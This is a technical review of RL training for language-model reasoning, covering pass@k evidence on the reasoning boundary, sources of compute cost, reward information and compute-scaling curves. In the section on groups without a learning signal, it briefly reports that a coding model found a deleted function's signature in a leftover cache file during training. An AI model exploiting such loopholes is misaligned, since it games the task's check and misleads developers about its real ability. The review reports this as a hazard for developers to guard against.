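Pass@k is a worse measure of ability on multiple-choice tests. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The base model's pass@256 was 100%, and the trained model's was 90.6%. Random guessing would also score almost 100%, so the base model's score doesn't show that it knew the answers. The trained model scored lower mostly because it kept choosing the same wrong option on some questions.

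Sampling can also miss an ability the model has. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 256 attempts will all fail about 8% of the time. Even after 256 failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the model would almost always solve the problem within 1,024 attempts.

The sampling settings also affect the result. Several of these studies sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. Those settings can exclude an unusual first step that has a probability of 1% under the base model. Tang and colleagues generated Ring's training rollouts at a temperature of 1.0. RL can therefore reinforce a solution that a test of the base model would never have sampled.

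These problems weaken the third step but don't refute it. Guessing inflates pass@k and limited sampling lowers it, and either could affect the base model and the trained model by different amounts.

### Most updates can't raise pass@256

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) questions the last step. It argues that ordinary RL would lower pass@k at high $k$ even if the model were learning to solve new problems, because most training goes to problems that can no longer raise pass@k.

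If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then pass@k for that problem and its rate of increase with $p$ are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp}=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Suppose one of 8 rollouts is correct. The simplest estimate of $p$ is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of $1-(7/8)^{256}$, about $1.4\times10^{-15}$ below 1. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. By this estimate, pass@256 has room to improve only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts. The researchers call updates on problems with at least one success overtraining with respect to pass@256.

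They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 problems in the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems at least 7 times out of 8, up from 16.0%. The table gives average scores on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems.

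| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The last three quarters of training raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Stopping after the first quarter would have kept nearly all of the pass@1 gain.

The estimate of 1/8 is too high for the hardest problems, though. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, about 1.6% of its 8-rollout groups will contain a success, and its pass@256 is only 40%. Such a success is a rare chance to reinforce a solution the model could easily lose, but the update counts as overtraining under the simple rule.

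In another experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it failed in all 8 rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests, whereas training only on problems the model solved more often could lower it. The model could learn from groups of failures because wrong answers earned a reward of −1 and the researchers didn't subtract the group's average, so each update made the sampled wrong answers less probable. GRPO does subtract the average, which leaves no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

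Training therefore never reinforced a correct solution to these problems. Making the model's usual mistakes less likely makes other attempts more likely, and some of those are correct. The higher pass@256 could come largely from this extra variety. The selected problems also included many that the base model could already solve given enough attempts. Even when a problem's pass@256 is 99%, 8 rollouts all fail about 87% of the time.

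The researchers' full method gives more weight to problems with few successes and skips those with four or more out of 8.

| Test | Base model, pass@256 (%) | Full method, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

The gain on the AIME is three problems out of 30, and the other scores barely changed. The method mainly prevented losses. It also had somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

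### Problems gained and lost

A fall in total pass@k doesn't rule out new ability, because a model can start solving some problems and stop solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues looked for both changes on 976 problems from OlympiadBench, MinervaMath and the 2025 AIME. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was correct.

| Change by epoch 20 | Problems | With at least 2 correct attempts | With at least 5 correct attempts |
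|---|---|---|---|
| Gained: unsolved by the base model, solved after RL | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost: solved by the base model, unsolved after RL | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

For gained problems, the last two columns count the trained model's correct attempts. For lost problems, they count the base model's.

Many of these changes could be sampling noise. If training left a problem's success rate unchanged and the two tests produced one success between them, that success would be equally likely to come from either model. With five successes, the chance that all came from the trained model would be about 3%. By that standard, 32 of the losses but only 3 of the gains are hard to explain by luck, and with 976 problems, chance could have produced some of those 3.

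The researchers conclude that RL does expand the reasoning boundary. Gains were more common early in training, with 70 problems gained at epoch 2, but again only 3 of these had five or more correct attempts. The experiment is much better evidence of losses than of gains. It does show that the total is a poor test of whether the model learned anything new, so the last step of the original argument is unreliable.

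### Discovery and sharpening in Ring

Tang and colleagues found that, early in Ring's training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They infer that zero RL begins with a discovery phase, in which the model starts to use ways of reasoning that were dormant after pre-training, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it learns to apply them consistently.

The early rise is evidence against the view that RL can only preserve or shrink the boundary. Ring's base model tended to write short answers, and such a model may be practically unable to solve a problem that needs thousands of tokens of working. If RL made such solutions common by gradually lengthening the reasoning, that would count as extending the boundary.

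It is less clear that discovery stopped when the curve flattened, because once a model solves nearly every problem in a test within 1,024 attempts, its score has little room to rise. The model might still have been learning to solve harder problems outside the test.

Ring's pass@1024 levelled off, whereas pass@256 fell in the overtraining experiment. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems during Ring's training, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues went through the same 7,500 problems 20 times. With harder problems, fewer updates would have been spent on material the model had already mastered. Ring also had a KL penalty in its first stage and a far larger base model, so we can't isolate the cause from this comparison.

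Tang and colleagues also argue that RL can't supply a concept or proof technique missing from the pre-training data. They call pre-trained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" but report no experiment that tests this. The claim is plausible for facts that a model could not work out for itself, such as the meaning of an unfamiliar term. It is less obvious for methods, because a long solution can combine familiar steps in an order that no document contains.

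### Training on hard problems

Under the overtraining account, training on hard problems should be better for the boundary than training on easy ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with GRPO for 512 steps on all the MATH problems, or on easier or harder subsets, and measured pass@128.

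| Training problems | OlympiadBench (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems gave the best result of the three on every test. But compared with the starting model, it raised the score by about one point on OlympiadBench, lowered it by about one point on Minerva and left it almost unchanged on MATH-500.

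When the researchers continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model got worse at easier problems and total pass@128 fell. On the problems that the starting model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since problems selected for having no successes can only improve on a retest. But training on the full dataset didn't produce the same improvement, so training on the hard problems probably did help.

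Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on whatever it learned first. They demonstrated it in a small image classifier, where they could control the initial training. They first trained the classifier on a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. Its pass@k fell, which didn't happen with a network that started from random weights. Training on the rare digits helped until the classifier began to forget the common ones. With only ten possible answers, though, pass@k in this experiment depends heavily on how much the network varies its guesses.

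To look for the same bias in language models, the researchers approximated the effect of training with a linear formula based on the starting model's gradients. The KL divergence between this approximation and the trained model was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RL-trained models and above 12 for two models fine-tuned on worked solutions. They conclude that RL mostly reuses the features a model already has.

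The two groups also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. A small internal change also doesn't have to mean a small change in ability. Runwal and colleagues found that RL altered a similar share of a model's weights whether the training worked well or badly.

### Adding solutions from a teacher

If the model never solves a problem, someone can supply the missing success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

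1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve at all.
3. Fine-tune the model on solutions to these 20 problems written by a teacher.
4. Run GRPO on problems suited to the model's current level.

Average pass@256 on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on about 38 problems that the starting models could solve.

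Some of these figures are doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 53 problems unsolved before training according to the published pass rates, but 86 according to the problem-by-problem count. Another starting model, distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@1 of 0% on the 2024 AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%. A score that low suggests the test cut off its responses at a length limit. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within that limit.

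The result also can't show whether RL alone extends the boundary, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on those solutions without the later RL. The result does suggest that a few examples can get RL started on problems where it would otherwise have nothing to reinforce, much as priming did for Llama on Countdown.

### What changes inside the model

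Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for new ability in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They used school arithmetic problems to examine 13 checkpoints from the RL training of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, between steps 200 and 2,600. For each checkpoint, they planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations) to distinguish the solutions with errors from those without.

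Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty example above a random correct one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For the altered number, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Results for two other kinds of error were similarly flat. A separate probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance in the middle of the reasoning.

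These results fit sharpening, since the model got better at answering without getting better at representing errors. But pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little internal change to find. Recognising a wrong number is also only one part of reasoning, and a model could learn to plan or to choose a better method without affecting this probe's results.

Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas it collapsed in other studies. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but the first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RL, and the rise amounts to three of the 128 problems they tested.

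### Conflicting results

Studies of ordinary RL disagree even about whether it expands or shrinks the boundary. The table compares their results on MATH-500. Qwen models had memorised part of this test, so their scores before RL are probably too high.

| Study | Starting model | $k$ | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
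| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 256 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 256 | 73.6 | 55.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 128 | 94.3 | 93.2 |

Llama's 18-point loss is too large for sampling to explain, but most of the other changes involve fewer than 20 of the 500 problems. Two studies that started from Qwen2.5-7B got opposite results after training on different problems.

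Studies can disagree just because the test is small. Yao and colleagues and Chen, Zheng and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the MATH training set, and both measured a pass@256 of 46.7% on the 2025 AIME afterwards. But one group had measured the base model at 46.7% and found no change, while the other had measured it at 53.3%, a difference of two problems, and found a loss of 6.6 points.

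The effect of longer training is more seriously disputed. Yao and colleagues predict that the boundary shrinks first and expands later. In their simplest model, a policy chooses among three actions: a common one with a decent reward, a rare one with a higher reward, and one with no reward. An action's logit changes in proportion to its current probability, so the rare action's logit barely changes at first while the common action becomes more likely. Once the common action is nearly certain, an occasional sample of the rare one receives an above-average reward, and probability gradually shifts towards it.

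This works only if the rare action has a higher expected reward, as when a rare method solves a problem more reliably than the usual one. If the rare method is only equally reliable, the reward wouldn't bring it back after an early collapse. Yao and colleagues also didn't run ordinary GRPO long enough to observe the predicted expansion. Instead, they tried a version that learns only from below-average attempts, which raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME to 66.7%. That agrees with the overtraining experiment, in which discouraging wrong answers also raised pass@256 more than reinforcing right ones did.

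Longer runs on mathematics suggest that more training can instead narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Pass@256 fell between epochs 5 and 20 in the overtraining experiment, and pass@128 fell when Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems. NVIDIA's researchers, however, claim that their much longer ProRL run expanded that range. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the task. In their explanation, a model has few solutions to forget on an unfamiliar kind of problem, so gains outweigh losses, while on familiar mathematics the losses can be larger. Their own experiments with language models used only mathematics, so they tested only the part about familiar problems.

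## Why a run costs so much compute

NVIDIA's researchers used about 16,000 GPU-hours on RL for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. By the estimate below, the arithmetic would have taken only about 330 GPU-hours at the GPUs' full speed. RL requires a lot of arithmetic, but the GPUs also spend much of the run waiting for data from memory or for the longest response to finish.

### The arithmetic in one training step

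Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. To process one token in a forward pass, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. A GRPO step combines these passes as follows.

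| Stage | Computation | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Forward pass for each new token | 2 |
| Scoring under the old model | Forward pass for the ratio in the clipped objective | 2 |
| Scoring under the reference model | Forward pass for the KL penalty | 2 |
| Update | Forward and backward pass | 6 |
| Total | | 12 |

Some recipes need less compute. Those without a KL penalty don't run a reference model, and those with only one update per batch can skip the old model's pass because the ratio is always 1. PPO needs more because a value model as big as the language model adds about 8 FLOP for its own scoring and update.

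For models such as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only those active parameters. It also leaves out attention, the operation that combines each token with the ones before it, which needs more compute as responses get longer. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis from early 2025, attention doubles the compute DeepSeek-V3 needs for generation from 2 to 4 FLOP per active parameter per token at an average length of 4,000 tokens.

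### An estimate for a small model

*Scaling Up RL* gives most of the numbers for a worked example. NVIDIA's researchers used 256 problems per batch, 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. If every response reached the limit, one step would process

$$256\times16\times8000\approx3.3\times10^{7}\ \text{tokens}$$

and require

$$12\times(1.5\times10^{9})\times(3.3\times10^{7})\approx5.9\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

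Over an assumed 2,000 steps, that comes to about $1.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16,000 GPU-hours could deliver up to $5.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP, of which the run used about 2%.

The true figure could be lower than this estimate because most responses were probably shorter than the limit, or higher because some later stages used 32 rollouts per problem or a limit of 16,000 tokens. The number of steps is also uncertain. The paper's introduction mentions training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but the run lasted about 500 hours on 32 GPUs, so even 100,000 steps would have left only 18 seconds for each. Even if the true total were three times the estimate, the GPUs would have used only about 6% of their capacity.

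Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pre-training, but their appendix gives 1–10% for RL, which fits this example better. Both RL ranges are assumptions, not measurements.

### Generating one token at a time

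Generation accounts for only a sixth of the 12 FLOP but usually takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In the survey's own tests, it took 49% for a workload with fairly short responses and 58% for one with long chains of thought. If generation takes 70% of the time and accounts for a sixth of the arithmetic, the GPUs compute about 12 times more slowly during generation than during the rest of the step.

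The bottleneck is memory bandwidth, because a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 1.5 billion weights takes up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.003 milliseconds. A GPU generating a single response therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. It can't work on several tokens of the response at once, because each token depends on the ones before it.

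Generating many responses together helps because they can share each read of the weights. In the example, 4,096 responses on 32 GPUs is 128 per GPU, which would raise the figure to at most 43%. The real figure is lower because the GPU also has to read the KV cache, the stored results for each response's earlier tokens. Responses can't share most of that data, and it grows as they get longer.

The update is much more efficient than generation because the text is already complete, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

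### Waiting for the longest response

As responses finish, fewer remain to share each reading of the model's weights. With four left on a GPU, the same calculation puts it at about 1% of its computing capacity. In synchronous training, the update can't start until the last response is complete. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba's ROLL Flash training system, notes that the longest responses can be more than 20 times the median length. According to *Seer* (2025), waiting for the longest responses can take up nearly half of generation time.

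More GPUs don't help much with this. Suppose that $N$ responses share $K$ places on the GPUs, that a new response starts whenever a place becomes free, and that responses take $\mu$ minutes on average and at most $L$. Lu and colleagues show that generation then takes no longer than

$$\frac{N}{K}\mu+L.$$

Suppose a run must generate 4,096 responses and can generate 1,024 at once. If a response takes 1 minute on average and 10 minutes at most, generating them all takes at most 14 minutes. Doubling the number that can be generated at once lowers this limit only to 12 minutes, because the longest response still takes 10.

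R1-Zero's schedule suggests how much time a run can spend waiting for its longest responses. The run had 650 rounds of 8,192 rollouts each, and a round took about 18 minutes on average, including the updates. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's public R1 service at around 50 tokens per second for each response. At that speed, a response takes 11 minutes to reach R1-Zero's first length limit and 22 minutes to reach the second. If one response in every round had reached the limit, generating those responses would have taken 143 of the run's 198 hours. The true figure may be much lower, since early responses were shorter and DeepSeek may have generated text faster during training.

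Developers could drop the longest responses, but a model that never learned from long responses would get little practice on problems that need them. *DORA* (2026) overgeneralizes in arguing that the longest responses contain the most information and are indispensable, since DAPO's longest samples often contained gibberish.

### Groups without a learning signal

A group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong takes as much compute to generate as any other. NVIDIA's researchers used dynamic sampling, which discards these groups before the update. A system that discards half its groups has to generate twice as many, which raises total compute by 17%, from 12 to 14 FLOP per parameter for each token it keeps. Training time can increase much more. If generation previously took 70% of each step and now takes twice as long, the step takes 70% longer.

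The problem can get worse as a model improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes a coding model that began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor's researchers selected and created harder ones during the run. In one kind of task, they removed a feature from a working program and had the model write it again, using the program's tests to check the result. Harder problems make better use of the GPUs, but developers have to build the tasks and watch for loopholes. In one case, the model found a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file.

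### Asynchronous generation

In asynchronous training, generation continues while the model is being updated. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used three-quarters of its GPUs for generation and the rest for training. Whenever new weights arrive, the generating GPUs pause, load them, recompute the KV cache and continue their unfinished responses. A response can therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

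The table compares training times for the same number of steps on the same number of GPUs. Fu and colleagues estimated the times for Verl, a widely used open-source training system, from measured speeds.

| Model size | AReaL, synchronous (hours) | verl, synchronous (hours) | AReaL, asynchronous (hours) | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 33.6 | 14.8 | 2.3× |
| 7 billion | 57.7 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 2.1× |
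| 14 billion | 48.8 | 44.4 | 21.9 | 2.0× |
| 32 billion | 51.1 | 46.4 | 31.1 | 1.5× |

The headline speedup of 2.77 times is for the smallest model, relative to AReaL's own synchronous version, which was slower than verl. The gain was smaller at 32 billion parameters, but size may not be the only reason, because the two smaller models trained on mathematics and the two larger ones on code. Final accuracy with asynchronous training was about the same or slightly higher. Lu and colleagues report a similar speedup of up to 2.24 times.

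Fu and colleagues used only models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They found that the advantage can shrink when responses are shorter, so a base model might benefit less early in training, when its responses are still short.

The main risk is that the model learns from text written by an outdated version of itself. Suppose an old version gave a token in a correct response a probability of 0.10, and the current version gives it 0.20. With a clipping limit of 0.2, ordinary PPO stops reinforcing the token above 0.12, so it can no longer contribute. Fu and colleagues instead used

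$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(uA,\ \operatorname{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the model that wrote the text and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the model just before the current training step. The limit is now 0.24, which is 20% above the recent probability. The first factor gives the token a weight of 2 to correct for how rarely the old version would have written it.

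The change made a large difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME. When the model trained on text from up to four training steps earlier, it scored 23.3% with ordinary PPO and 42.2% with the modified version, close to the 42.0% it scored after synchronous training. With no limit on the text's age, the modified version's score fell to 36.9%.

In late 2025, *Seer* reported that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because it was more stable. They can speed it up with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once. The GPU then reads the weights fewer times, and the training text still comes from the current model. But each update changes the model, so the drafting method can quickly become less accurate at predicting its tokens.

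DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all of its RL, according to its September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Its GPUs alternate between generating responses and training the model. Once enough responses are complete, the GPUs switch to training, which interrupts the responses still in progress.

Published speedups are hard to compare or combine. Some methods generate the same responses faster, while others are meant to let the model learn as much from fewer responses. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found reported gains of both kinds for only 12. A method that doubles generation speed saves nothing if the model then needs twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

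### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a total training cost of 294,000 dollars, assuming that an H800 rents for 2 dollars an hour.

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | 294,000 |

Some reports give the number of GPUs as 648, probably because the asterisk was dropped from the paper's "64*8", which is 512. The table is consistent with 512, since 512 GPUs running for 198 hours use about 101,000 GPU-hours, while 648 would use about 128,000.

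The total leaves out the base model, salaries, and preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.66 million H800 hours, or about $5.3 million at the same rate.

Such experiments can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. These figures have wide margins of error and include pre-training, but they suggest that the cost of a successful run is a poor guide to the cost of developing the model.

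R1-Zero's GPU utilisation was also low. Its 5.3 million rollouts contain about 21 billion tokens, using Epoch AI's estimated average of 4,000 tokens per rollout. At 12 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, the run needed about $9.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or 2.6% of the GPUs' 16-bit peak capacity. The average may be too low because responses got longer late in the run, but doubling it would raise utilisation only to about 5%.

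Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL cost about a million dollars, which was five times too high. Its analysis came out before DeepSeek disclosed the batch size, and it assumed 1,024 problems per step with 64 rollouts each, 128 times as many rollouts as DeepSeek used. Epoch AI also assumed that RL would use the GPUs as efficiently as pre-training, and dismissed a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. This second error made the estimate lower and partly offset the first.

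### RL's share of training compute

R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training but only about 0.3% as much arithmetic. Each GPU-hour of pre-training did about 13 times as much useful arithmetic as a GPU-hour of RL, partly because DeepSeek used faster 8-bit calculations for much of pre-training. Comparisons between RL and pre-training therefore depend heavily on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic.

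| Run | GPUs | GPU-hours | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800 | 101,000 | 3.8% of the GPU-hours |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 32 H100 | 16,000 | Not reported |
| AReaL, 32 billion parameters, asynchronous | 384 H800 | 11,900 | Not reported |
| Composer 1.5 | Not reported | Not reported | More than 100%, unit not stated |

The last row comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The company used 20 times as much RL as it had for Composer 1, starting from the same pre-trained model. It reports that post-training (all training after pre-training) used more compute than pre-training.

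Cursor doesn't say whether it counted arithmetic or GPU-hours. If RL was as inefficient as in R1-Zero, then with equal GPU-hours it did only about 8% as much arithmetic as pre-training. The comparison also depends on how much compute the base model took to train, and Cursor gives no absolute figures. But the result shows that RL is no longer always a small addition to pre-training. The later Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor gives no similar comparison for it.

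### How much information a reward carries

Even with perfect utilisation, a reward provides little information for the amount of text the model must generate to get it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

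In RL, a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information for a whole response. If the response has more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

A reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of $p$, the average information in bits is

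$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Success rate | Bits per response | Tokens per bit, for 10,000-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 876,000 |

When success is rare, another failure gives the model almost no information. The same is true of another success on an easy problem, so a 90% success rate gives an average of 0.47 bits per attempt, the same as a 10% rate. GRPO uses even less information, because groups in which every attempt fails give no signal.

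These figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn from the reward, and Ord notes that a model may not reach them in either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the limit. Cursor uses a more targeted method to train Composer 2.5 on responses that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and computes how the model's token probabilities change. It then trains the model towards the new probabilities with the reminder removed, but only at that point in the response. This gives the model information about many possible tokens at the place where it went wrong.

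The argument's main weakness is that some bits are far more useful than others. R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards could have supplied at most about 10.6 million bits (1.3 megabytes) over the whole run, while pre-training supplied about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Yet those rewards were enough to produce R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME. Much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a comment, while a reward indicates whether the model's method worked. Shao and colleagues' random rewards are an even clearer counterexample, because they carried no information about which answers were right but still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL can therefore also bring out abilities the model already gained in pre-training.

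Ord acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others and suggests that the shortage of bits may limit a model's gains on other tasks more than its gains on the tasks it trains on. A model could then become very good at the trained tasks and improve little elsewhere. This is plausible, but counting bits isn't enough to establish it.

Low information per token also doesn't mean that returns to additional compute must fall faster. Suppose performance in pre-training rises with compute $C$ as $a+b\log_{10}C$, and RL gets the same benefit from each bit but needs 10,000 times as much compute to obtain it. RL's performance would then be

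$$a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^4}=(a-4b)+b\log_{10}C.$$

The curve is lower, but its slope is the same. Multiplying compute by ten still adds $b$.

The slope falls only if each bit takes more compute as training continues, which can happen when responses get longer. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is then half what it would be at a fixed length. Developers can limit this drop by controlling response length, though harder problems may need longer responses.

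## How performance grows with RL compute

A developer with ten times as much compute needs to know how much better a model will get, and whether a recipe that does well in a short run will still do well in a long one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study these questions in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

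### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 53,000 problems in their dataset. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each one and recorded the average pass rate. They then fitted a curve that rises slowly at first, speeds up and levels off:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute in GPU-hours and $R(C)$ is the pass rate after that much training. $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

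Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, $B=1$ | Pass rate, $B=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16,000 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With $B=1$, the first 4,000 hours add about 21 percentage points and the last 84,000 add less than 7. With a larger $B$, the model takes longer to reach scores below the midpoint and less time to reach scores above it.

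### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling matters most for a long training run, because a recipe with a higher ceiling eventually performs better even if it learns more slowly. Khatri and colleagues first looked for settings that raised the ceiling. They changed one setting at a time in a GRPO-like baseline, using runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

CISPO (the loss used for Ring) and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO's clipped loss. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact clipping limit, while CISPO did about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. Using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer, which produces the logits, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between generation and training software that also destabilised Ring.

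Other settings mainly changed how quickly performance approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues adopted PipelineRL, an asynchronous method that, like AReaL, updates the weights while responses are still being generated. The model approached a similar ceiling with less compute because the GPUs spent less time idle. Three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well.

The ceilings from these short runs are uncertain. The researchers left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early rise follows a different pattern. At about 1.5 GPU-hours per step, that leaves only about 17 measurements from a 4,000-hour run to fit a curve with three unknowns. The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10% of its responses were reaching the length limit, so the researchers couldn't confirm its ceiling by training it longer.

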